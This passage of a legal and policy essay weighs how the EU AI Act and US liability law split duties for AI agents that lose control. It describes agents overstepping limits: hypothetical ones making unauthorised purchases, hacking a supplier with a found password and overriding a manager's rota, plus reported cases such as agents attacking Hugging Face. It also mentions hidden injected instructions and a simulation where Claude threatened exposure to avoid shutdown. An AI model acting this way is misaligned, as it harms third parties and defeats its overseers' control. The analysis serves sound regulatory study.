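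The power to refuse is the most persuasive of the four because it requires no technical knowledge. A firm that can't judge an agent can keep its human buyer instead. But refusing sensibly requires some idea of the risk, and a firm may find it hard to stop using a product it relies on. According to National Law Review, most businesses can't realistically leave Meta's platforms. Under Meta's paused terms, those businesses would have been responsible for AI features they had not chosen, unless they noticed them and switched them off.

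Real incidents give the argument mixed support. A duty on deployers would have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the models itself. But in the 2025 Replit case, the duty would have fallen on the customer, Jason Lemkin, who had no way to enforce his instruction to stop making changes.

### Whether deployers could manage it

Dunmore can't change the model and can hardly measure how often it breaks a rule. Defenders of this arrangement can reply that Dunmore doesn't need to, because a €50,000 card limit works whatever the model does. This is a good reply for a purchasing agent, but a weaker one for a more capable agent that can find flaws in the barriers, and for work where the damage isn't measured in money.

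Reviewing the agent's work takes more time than limiting its card. If Dunmore's manager spent three minutes on each of 18,250 purchases a year, she would need about 910 hours, roughly half a full-time job, and Dunmore bought the agent to save a buyer's time. Reviewing only payments to new sellers would take minutes a week, but Tarbox would have to build an alert for them.

A small firm can also buy expertise it doesn't have. Suppose an independent test of the agent costs €50,000. That is over four times what Dunmore pays for the product in a year, so Dunmore won't commission it alone. If Tarbox commissioned one test for 100 customers, it would cost €500 per customer. The option of buying expertise therefore supports a duty on Tarbox at least as much as one on Dunmore.

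The remaining objection is that a deployer may be unable to pay for the harm its agent does to others. Insurance works well for this when customers' accidents are unrelated. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of causing a loss of €147,000. The average annual cost is €1,470 per firm whether the failures are separate or come from one flaw in the model they share, but a shared flaw could leave the insurer with all 10,000 claims at once instead of about 100 a year.

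| | Separate failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 1% for each firm independently | 1% that every firm fails together |
| Average claims per year | €14.7 million | €14.7 million |
| Claims in a bad year | About €19 million | €1.47 billion |

Keith reports a discussion in which experts said that AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly, and that different companies' systems may have similar weaknesses. They also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear accident law under which reactor operators share the cost of an accident too large for one operator's insurance. That works because the other reactors are still running and earning money. If a flaw in Lindqvist's model hit all its customers in the same week, a fund made up only of those customers would have nobody left to contribute, so Lindqvist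 or firms using other models would have to pay into it too.

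## Duties divided by role: the EU AI Act

Contract terms bind only the companies that accept them, so they create no duties between Lindqvist and Dunmore. The EU AI Act can apply to every company in the chain, and it gives model providers, system providers and deployers different duties.

The EU AI Act originally dealt with AI systems and made their providers mainly accountable, according to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE. Large general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, so legislators added separate rules for models. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed some duties and postponed others. The amended text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has three main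 layers of duties.

| Who has the duty | Main provisions | What they require | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Articles 53 and 55 | Documentation; for the most capable models, also risk assessment, incident reports and security | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Risk management, a design that people can oversee, accuracy and robustness | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
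| Deployer of a high-risk system | Article 26 | Human oversight, monitoring, incident reports, logs | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Duties on the model provider

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep records of how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also prepare information for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. These duties apply to Lindqvist even though it is Californian, because the Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market. Lindqvist must also appoint a representative in the EU, whom the AI Office can contact instead. This requirement weakens the argument that Dunmore should be regulated simply because a European authority can reach it more easily.

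Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Lindqvist used 3 × 10²⁶, or thirty times as many. Under Article 55, it must therefore:

- evaluate the model by current methods, including tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
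- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the machines that run it.

Article 55 doesn't mention loss of control, but the Code of Practice does. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Code asks providers to work out for themselves which systemic risks could follow from their model's capabilities and likely uses. It also requires them always to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. If Lindqvist follows the Code, it must assess loss of control even if it thinks the risk is remote. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

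Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from Lindqvist and test the model. It would be looking for risks that could affect the whole EU, so it would have little interest in one firm's tyre orders, but it might be interested if the model tended to ignore written limits at thousands of firms.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. However, Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. It is unclear how the two provisions would apply to a research model that a company never meant to release, such as one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack.

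### Duties for high-risk uses

Most of Tarbox's and Dunmore's duties under the Act apply only if the system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment, credit and law enforcement.

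Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must consider how much the deployer is likely to know. It must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it has set beforehand. If Tarbox set a limit of one failure in 1,000 tasks, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting it, ten times the number of mock weekends it ran. The Act doesn't set the limit and requires only that it suit the system's purpose.

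Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override its output and halt it with a stop button or similar control. The provider can build these measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness includes coping with errors that arise when the system interacts with people or other software. Cybersecurity includes protection against inputs designed to trick a model, which would cover instructions that a seller hid in a quotation.

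The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. If Dunmore used a high-risk system, it would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the system and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If Dunmore had reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a risk, it would have to suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system.

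Breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though countries must take smaller firms' economic viability into account when they set penalties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers' duties do not begin until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The same dates apply to providers of high-risk systems. Until then, the model provider is the only one of the three with duties on loss of control.

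### How a deployer becomes a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without building anything. According to European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when a deployer, distributor or other company does one of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system
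- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A deployer can easily do the last of these by accident. Suppose Dunmore's manager asks the purchasing agent to assign warehouse tasks according to how quickly each person has worked. Annex III lists allocating work based on individual behaviour, so Dunmore would become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any code. It would need to manage risks, run tests and complete a conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements), even though it didn't build the product and can't inspect the model.

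Tarbox would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help Dunmore comply. The 2026 amendments specify that Tarbox must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell Dunmore about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing. They also introduced fines for companies that don't provide this help.

Tarbox can avoid all of this by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It then has no handover duty, but Dunmore still has the provider's duties if it goes ahead anyway. This is fair to Tarbox, which forbade the use, and should deter a careful customer. But a supplier that doesn't want to sell to high-risk users has every reason to include the exclusion, and if a customer ignored it, the warehouse staff would be at risk. That customer would have the most duties,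 despite knowing the least about the agent, and no right to its supplier's help.

Even without an exclusion, Tarbox can tell Dunmore only about the limitations it knows. The handover duty falls on the company that supplied the system, so the duty doesn't require Lindqvist to tell Dunmore anything about the model.

Agents also change in use, which the rule on modifications doesn't handle well. Reed and colleagues cite work by Nannini and others on "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate. If the agent gradually learned from past shortages that unlisted sellers deliver faster, neither Tarbox nor Dunmore would have modified it. Tarbox would presumably remain the provider, but the agent would no longer behave as it did when Tarbox assessed it.

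### Changes to the model

The rules for changing a model differ from those for changing a system. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that fine-tuning a general-purpose model doesn't automatically give a company all of a model provider's duties. Tarbox's fine-tuning used far less computing power than the guidelines' threshold, which is a third of the amount used to train the original model, so Lindqvist remains the only model provider.

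At the system level, a company's role depends mostly on the system's purpose, while at the model level it depends largely on how much computing power was used to modify the model. Neither test measures how much a change alters the model's propensities. Computing power is easy to measure, and without a threshold, thousands of small firms could have to document models they barely changed. But the amount of computing power used is a poor guide to whether a modified model will still follow a supplier list.

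### When a disclaimer is enough

A provider decides what its system is for, so it could try to avoid the high-risk rules by stating that the system isn't for high-risk uses. This is a particular problem with agents, which can do many jobs. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

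If Tarbox advertised its agent as an assistant for any office task, the draft guidelines could make it the provider of a high-risk system even if its terms of service prohibited managing staff. If it consistently described the product as a purchasing agent, it would probably avoid this. Consistent wording would also help Tarbox because a clear exclusion removes the handover duty. The guidelines can't stop a customer from deciding on its own to use the agent to manage staff.

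### The example, twice

If Tarbox describes the purchasing agent consistently, the agent is not high-risk, because buying packaging and tyres isn't on the Annex III list and the agent isn't a safety component. Lindqvist must still assess loss of control as a systemic risk and give Tarbox basic documentation about the model. Meyers and colleagues note that the EU's general market surveillance rules require providers of all relevant AI systems to report suspected risks to the authorities and cooperate with their investigations, so Tarbox has some duties after the sale. But the Act doesn't require Tarbox to check sellers in code, or Dunmore to limit the card or read the logs. The agent could place all thirty orders without any of the three companies breaking the Act.

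Suppose Tarbox sells another version, which assigns shifts and tasks to warehouse staff based on their past performance. Dunmore's manager has written in the instructions that nobody may work more than four nights a week. One week, half the staff are ill, and the agent gives the fastest packer seven nights. The manager takes her off the rota, and the agent puts her back.

This is a high-risk use. The Act's exception for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks never applies to a system that profiles people, as this one probably does. Once the duties start in December 2027, Tarbox would have to consider what the agent might do when staff are short, because that is a foreseeable risk to workers' health. It would have to test for this and give the manager a working way to override the rota. Dunmore would have to train the manager, give her authority to intervene, and suspend the agent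 when it kept reversing her decision. If the shifts broke EU rules that protect fundamental rights, Dunmore might also have to report a serious incident.

| | Purchasing agent | Staff scheduling agent, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist | Assesses loss of control as a systemic risk, documents the model for Tarbox | The same, plus a written agreement with Tarbox on information and access |
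| Tarbox | Reports suspected risks, cooperates with authorities | Also manages and tests for risks, designs for oversight and robustness, writes instructions |
| Dunmore | No oversight duty | Assigns trained overseers, monitors, suspends if necessary, reports incidents, keeps logs |

In both versions, the agent ignores a rule that exists only in its instructions when the rule becomes inconvenient. The duties differ because the agent does different work in each version. For the purchasing agent, only the model provider has a duty to consider loss of control, so the Act is closer to SB 53 than you would expect from its three layers.

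### What the deployer knows about loss of control

Even when Article 26 applies, it doesn't specifically require Dunmore to assess or prevent loss of control. Dunmore's overseers can still catch it, as when a manager notices that the agent has reversed her decision and shuts it down. Article 14 helps by requiring that overseers be able to detect unexpected performance. But Dunmore has to monitor the system on the basis of Tarbox's instructions, which must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. If Tarbox doesn't know that the model sometimes overrides its users, it won't instruct Dunmore to look for this.

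The reason Tarbox may not know is partly in the Act's annexes, which list the minimum information that each reader receives.

| From | To | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist | The AI Office, on request | Training details, evaluation results, how Lindqvist tested the model adversarially and aligned it |
| Lindqvist | Tarbox | Intended tasks, acceptable use, architecture, input and output formats, how to integrate the model, information on training data |
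| Tarbox | Dunmore, for high-risk systems only | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures, how to read the logs |

Evaluation results are on the AI Office's list of required information but not on Tarbox's. The AI Office may therefore learn how often the model exceeds its limits without Tarbox or Dunmore finding out, though this is what Dunmore would most like to know. Tarbox could reasonably argue that it is entitled to more, because Article 53 requires documentation that gives system providers a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", and a tendency to ignore written rules is a serious limitation for anyone building an agent. Lindqvist could reply that detailed results are trade secrets, which the same article protects. Tarbox can complain to the AI Office if it thinks Lindqvist has broken the rules. Dunmore can complain to its national authority but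 has no specific right to information from Lindqvist.

Lindqvist can publish more than the minimum, and large developers' system cards often contain evaluation results. California requires only summaries from these developers, so for now a Dutch freight firm may learn more from what a developer publishes voluntarily than from the information it is entitled to under either law.

### The case for dividing duties

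The best argument for dividing the duties is that each company can take precautions the others can't. If one company had the whole duty, the others' precautions would depend on goodwill, contracts or fear of losing money. Dividing the duties lets the Act require a precaution from the company that can take it.

Better training and good barriers also compensate for each other's failures, as in the hypothetical calculation for 10,000 organisations. A law that requires only one of these safeguards loses this protection.

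Regulation can help smaller firms get information, too. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its model or tools must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Without this rule, Tarbox might never persuade a supplier as large as Lindqvist to accept such a term. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, which would save Tarbox legal fees. The sentence authorising those terms covers suppliers of tools, services, components and processes but doesn't mention suppliers of models, although a model could perhaps count as a component.

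The Act's structure also resembles the economic argument for extra care. In the earlier example, a deployer's precautions were worth adding to the provider's only when the expected harm was above 15. The Act likewise adds duties for deployers when the use is high-risk. However, it classifies uses as high-risk mainly by a list of fields, which is a rough substitute for the size of the harm. The list covers a modest tool that ranks job applicants but not an agent that can spend €200,000 a month without supervision. This makes sense for discrimination and other threats to people's rights, which were a central concern of the Act, but the list is less useful for identifying where a loss of control would do the most damage.

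### Information that doesn't travel

Critics of the Act mostly accept that several companies should have duties, but object to how it connects those companies. Meyers and colleagues find that the Act doesn't require providers of less capable general-purpose models, those without systemic risk, to monitor them after release. It also doesn't require these providers and the companies downstream to tell each other about serious incidents. If Tarbox switched to a smaller model from another company, that company might never hear about a failure that hundreds of its customers had seen.

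Lindqvist has to track serious incidents because its model has systemic risk, but it may not hear about them either. A deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the system's provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities, but it doesn't have to tell the model provider. Dunmore would tell Tarbox, and Lindqvist, the only company that could retrain the model, wouldn't receive the report unless Tarbox or the authorities passed it on.

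Gardhouse and colleagues go further, arguing that duties to disclose information can't fully deal with divided responsibility for agents. Nobody can disclose a risk that has yet to appear in use. They also think that regulators who check companies only occasionally can't oversee agents effectively. Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about supervision after the event and want regulators to be more active.

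Meyers and colleagues think it can be useful to make one company mainly responsible before release, because this avoids duplicated work. After release, they propose requiring every company in the chain to share whatever information the others need to meet their duties and resolve incidents. The AI Office would issue guidance on what to share, and there could be templates and a way to settle disputes. They also suggest an industry-wide system for reporting incidents in a standard format, with protection for trade secrets.

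Sharing information would help most with failures that somebody has already seen. Dunmore's report about the packer's shifts would reach Lindqvist along with similar reports from other firms. Sharing wouldn't reveal the combination of an open browser and an unenforced supplier list before anything went wrong, because Tarbox and Dunmore would have had no incident to report. Amazon and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported the paper, which may be relevant to its warning that unclear duties could discourage companies from supplying components. But the proposal to share information would add work for companies like them.

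A smaller fix would not need a new law. The Commission can amend the lists of documentation to reflect technical developments, so it could require model providers to tell system providers how well their models stayed within authorised limits in evaluations. Tarbox would then know whether to rely on written instructions or put a rule in code. The results would still be averages from the provider's tests, but even averages, such as OpenAI's figures for unauthorised transactions, can help a company choose a model and write its instructions.

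### Tool suppliers and other companies between the layers

The Act's main layers leave out the email service, the card issuer and the sellers' websites in Dunmore's case, because they neither built the agent nor use it. If the system is high-risk, some of them might count as suppliers of tools or services that must make a written agreement with Tarbox. If it isn't, the Act requires no agreement. Suppliers that publish free and open-source tools don't need one in either case, although this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

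Written agreements also work only with suppliers that Tarbox knows about. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent can recruit other AI systems as assistants while it works, and some of them may be untrustworthy. If Dunmore's agent found a price comparison service online and asked its chatbot for tyres, nobody would have made an agreement with that service. Tarbox could solve this by limiting the agent to approved tools, but that would make the agent less useful.

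Another gap, according to Meyers and colleagues, is that the Act barely considers cloud platforms that host many companies' models, even though these platforms could be crucial for monitoring risks and sharing information. A platform like Amazon's Bedrock may hold logs that the model provider can't see. Requiring it to pass on serious warnings would be sensible, provided it could do so without giving customers' data to the model provider.

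*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a different fix, a register of AI systems that would record which company holds each layer. An investigator could then quickly tell that Tarbox wrote the payment code and Lindqvist trained the model. But a register can't show that two layers work badly together, which is how the tyre orders happened.

### Relying on someone else

Dividing a duty can also make each company less careful. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that deployers commonly respond to their Article 26 duties by saying, "That is the vendor's job." This is one consultant's experience, but it matches Brown's interviews, in which AI practitioners usually thought someone else should fix harms. Anthropic and Irregular each relied on the other to notice an open connection.

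Some invented numbers show when this matters. Suppose that one company with the whole duty would catch 90% of dangerous failures and miss 10%. If two companies share the duty, and each catches 90% independently, they miss only

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 60%, together they miss

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%,

which is worse than one careful company.

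| Share that each company catches | Missed by one company | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Two companies together catch as many failures as the single careful company if each catches at least about 68% of them, and three do if each catches about 54%. Dividing the duties can therefore work even if each company is fairly careless. But these figures hold only if the checks are independent, and companies that use the same model or the same test results will tend to miss the same failures. If Tarbox and Dunmore both relied on Lindqvist's evaluations, their checks would add much less than the table suggests.

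The remedy is to give each company a specific task. If Tarbox and Dunmore are both told to "ensure appropriate oversight", each can assume that the other has dealt with it. The instructions should instead say that Tarbox checks every seller in code and Dunmore compares the card statement with the orders every Monday. Article 14 partly does this by requiring the provider to decide which oversight measures to build into the system and which to leave to the deployer. Reed and colleagues' proposal to divide responsibility by contribution and control is a good principle for setting these tasks, but regulators and companies would still have to write them.

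*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) reports a related criticism by Veale and Borgesius that the separation between provider and deployer doesn't cleanly reflect how companies develop systems and share responsibility. It also warns that people often mistake a model that passes a fairness test for a system that is fair overall. The same mistake is easy to make with loss of control, because a purchasing agent built on a model that passed every test can still have unrestricted browser access and no limit on its orders.

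### Agents that fit no category

Meyers and colleagues think that agents fit neither the high-risk category nor the rules for general-purpose models, and that much of their risk depends on deployment choices. They recommend that the AI Office first watch how well contracts, market pressure and existing duties deal with general-purpose systems, then base further guidance on what it finds. This would avoid setting rules too early, but it would give companies with weak controls more time, on top of the year they already get from the postponement to December 2027.

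Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Article 15's standards suit agents. Accuracy is easy to measure for tasks with a right answer, such as image recognition, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance may have no single correct decision. They think robustness is closer to what matters but difficult to achieve. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude had a business goal and learned from company emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. Claude understood its goal but used means that nobody wanted, so a test of whether it met the goal could miss the problem.

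Legislators would have to amend the Act to put powerful purchasing agents like Dunmore's on the high-risk list. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, and it must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether people can override it. But it can add only uses within the eight existing areas, and routine purchasing isn't in any of them. Until the Act is amended, companies can sign voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95 that apply high-risk requirements to ordinary systems. Tarbox could sign one and advertise it, and Dunmore could ask it to do so before renewing its subscription.

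## Who pays after the harm: liability rules

Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act would get Dunmore its €147,000 back, so it would have to rely on liability rules. The Trump administration prefers those rules to new regulation. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would be more effective. She also reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough. Few precedents show how careful companies have to be or whether developers or users should pay.

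Dunmore's claim is mainly a matter of contract, and the contract may cap what it can recover. Tort law matters more to outsiders because it covers wrongs even between people who have no contract. Suppose that on the same weekend the agent used a password it found online to log in to the ordering system of Kuiper, one of the forty approved suppliers, and cancelled other customers' reservations to free up tyres. This cost Kuiper €600,000 in lost sales and repairs. For the American rules, assume that Kuiper sues in California, where Lindqvist is based.

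### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Kuiper would have to show that a company owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a loss the law recognises. Kuiper's best argument is against Tarbox, which could have blocked any password that Dunmore hadn't issued. Dunmore is also an obvious defendant because it gave the agent an open browser. The case against Lindqvist depends on how it trained and tested the model, and most of that evidence is in Lindqvist's files.

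Lindqvist would struggle to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. Hawthorne (2026) points out in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that leaders of AI companies have said even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from doing things their users didn't authorise. But these statements also help the defence, because if the best safeguards sometimes fail, one failure doesn't prove that Lindqvist was careless.

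Weil thinks the main difficulty in suing a developer is proving fault, because the victim must first establish what counts as reasonable care in training and containing an advanced model. He wrote in July 2026, soon after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's best argument then was that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards, but Weil thought relaxing them might have been reasonable in a test. In August, OpenAI published a report describing the alerts its staff had seen before the attack. Negligence now looks easier to argue than it did in July, but only because OpenAI published that evidence.

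Official standards would give courts a benchmark for judging a company's conduct. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the US standards agency NIST to write standards for organisations that use AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If those standards called for restricted browsers, Kuiper could argue that Dunmore's open browser fell short of them. The standards would help Kuiper less against Lindqvist because they concern the use of agents rather than the training of models.

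### Product liability

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective. In American design-defect cases, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Kuiper could easily describe such a design for Tarbox's agent, but would find it much harder to specify a better way to train Lindqvist's model.

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let a claim against a chatbot company go ahead. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court ruled that the app could be a product, and the claims concerned the app's design rather than what it expressed. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, says that applying product law to AI has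 produced inconsistent results. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would classify AI systems as products.

Classification alone wouldn't help Dunmore, because American courts generally leave a buyer's purely financial losses to contract law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would make developers liable for financial harm and prevent companies from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

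The EU's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, defines software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by defects even if they were careful. So are the makers of defective components, and Lindqvist's model is probably a component because the agent can't work without it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Companies can't remove the victim's rights by contract. Dunmore isn't a manufacturer, so the Directive would apply to it only in special cases, for instance if it had substantially modified the agent.

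However, only individuals can claim. The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data that the victim doesn't use purely for work, so it gives Dunmore and Kuiper nothing. It might help the packer whom the scheduling agent assigned seven night shifts in a row, if she collapsed from exhaustion. A court could order Tarbox and Lindqvist to disclose evidence and presume a defect if they refused. It could also presume a defect if she showed that one was likely but the technology was too complex for her to prove it.

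Lindqvist would have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence in some cases. The difficulty of detecting rare behaviour in tests would support the defence. A system card that had already reported the behaviour would defeat it, which gives companies an uncomfortable incentive to leave such findings out.

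### Why an employer's liability doesn't reach AI

If a buyer employed by Dunmore had broken into Kuiper's system to find tyres, Dunmore would probably have had to pay, however carefully it had hired and supervised him. Employers are liable for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work, a doctrine called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). Weil explains that the doctrine doesn't apply to an AI agent because the agent is not an employee or a legal person. It therefore has no duties to breach, and there is no wrong for which Dunmore could be liable.

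Dickinson Wright takes a stricter view of companies' responsibility, based on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law that treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On this view, a company can't avoid responsibility by saying its agent acted on its own. The argument works well for contracts, since under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a software agent's order can bind a company even if no person reviewed it. It is less convincing for accidents. A van is also an instrument, but its owner isn't automatically liable when the brakes fail without warning. Even if the agent is a tool, Kuiper would still have to show that someone was careless with it.

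Lawmakers could give AI systems legal duties and make their owners liable for breaches, as employers are for their employees. Weil illustrates the limits of this liability with a nightclub. The club is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. An agent that breaks into Kuiper's system to find tyres resembles the first bouncer, because it is doing Dunmore's job badly. An agent pursuing an unintended goal of its own that it acquired in training would resemble the second, and the company would probably not have to pay. Employer-style liability would therefore cover shortcuts but miss the form of misalignment that could lead to the worst losses of control.

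### Computer-misuse law and intent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims who have lost at least $5,000 sue. But it covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at Dunmore, Tarbox or Lindqvist intended the agent to log in to Kuiper's system. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

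The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing OpenAI under California's computer-access law, arguing that the company can't escape the consequences by blaming an AI. The law firm Dickinson Wright notes that state hacking laws, like the federal one, generally require intentional or knowing conduct. A company that kept running an agent after learning that it had broken into other people's systems would be much easier to sue than one that didn't know.

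California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers Lindqvist, Tarbox and Dunmore. The law doesn't create any new liability, and defendants can still dispute what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. Dunmore, for example, could argue that no reasonable firm would have expected the agent to do what it did. Defendants can also blame others, including Kuiper if it left the password online.

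### Bills that cover operators and developers

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would avoid the problem of intent by setting separate tests for operators and developers. According to MeriTalk, a news service that covers government technology, the Act would make operators, which are companies like Dunmore that run agents, liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable, under both civil and criminal law, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block offending companies.

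That summary leaves it unclear whether an operator is liable when its agent acts recklessly or only when the operator itself does. Hawley's earlier outline, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, favours the second reading, since he wanted users to be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". If the agent's recklessness were enough, Dunmore could be liable for the break-in despite taking every precaution. If Dunmore itself has to be reckless, Kuiper would probably need to show that Dunmore ignored a risk it knew about, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

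The legal test for developers is easier to apply to Lindqvist because large developers test their models' hacking abilities and publish the results. The phrase "had reason to know" should discourage companies from testing less in order to know less. The legal test is harder to apply to Tarbox, which built the agent but not the model. If "developer" means the company that built the agent, the term might fit Tarbox better than Lindqvist. The bill covers only hacking, so it would help Kuiper but not Dunmore, whose agent bought tyres on an ordinary website.

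Representative Lori Trahan released her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That would help Kuiper, which has no contract with any company in the chain. Crowell & Moring describe both proposals as creating claims against operators and developers over hacking incidents.

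Neither proposal is law. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to push for AI legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain while a Republican president is in office.

### Strict liability for developers

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply it to activities that remain dangerous despite precautions, such as blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was. Weil argues that developing frontier AI belongs in this category because no one can make such a model reliably safe. Ohm has also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

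The rule Weil argues for would address the problem with negligence, because Kuiper would no longer have to show what careful training looks like. It would still have to prove that the model caused its loss. Developers would also have a reason to take precautions that a court would never think to ask about, since they would pay for failures even if they had been careful. Weil's example is the Hugging Face case, in which he argued that OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless, but OpenAI's later report makes it look more like ordinary negligence. His argument doesn't depend on this incident, but it would be stronger with a case in which a developer had clearly done everything reasonable.

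Bills in Rhode Island and New York follow a similar principle. They would make the developer liable, however careful it was, when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor a company that fine-tuned or built on the model intended it or was negligent.

#### Will it stop useful models?

The first objection to strict liability is over-deterrence. Suppose a model is worth 100 to its users and causes expected harm of 60 to outsiders, so releasing it has a net benefit of 40. If Lindqvist can charge users only 50, strict liability turns the release into an expected loss of 10, and Lindqvist keeps the model back. Some senators have a related worry. Joni Ernst told the Senate hearing that America must keep innovating and not fall behind China.

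Negligence can cause the opposite mistake. If a model is worth 100 and its expected harm after reasonable care is 150, Lindqvist would still profit from releasing it, because outsiders would bear the harm. Strict liability would stop that release. The objection to strict liability is therefore strongest when developers capture little of a model's value. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because a company that gives its model away would pay for the harm while earning little or nothing from users. Weil's rule would probably discourage open publication more than sales of access.

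#### Will it make deployers careless?

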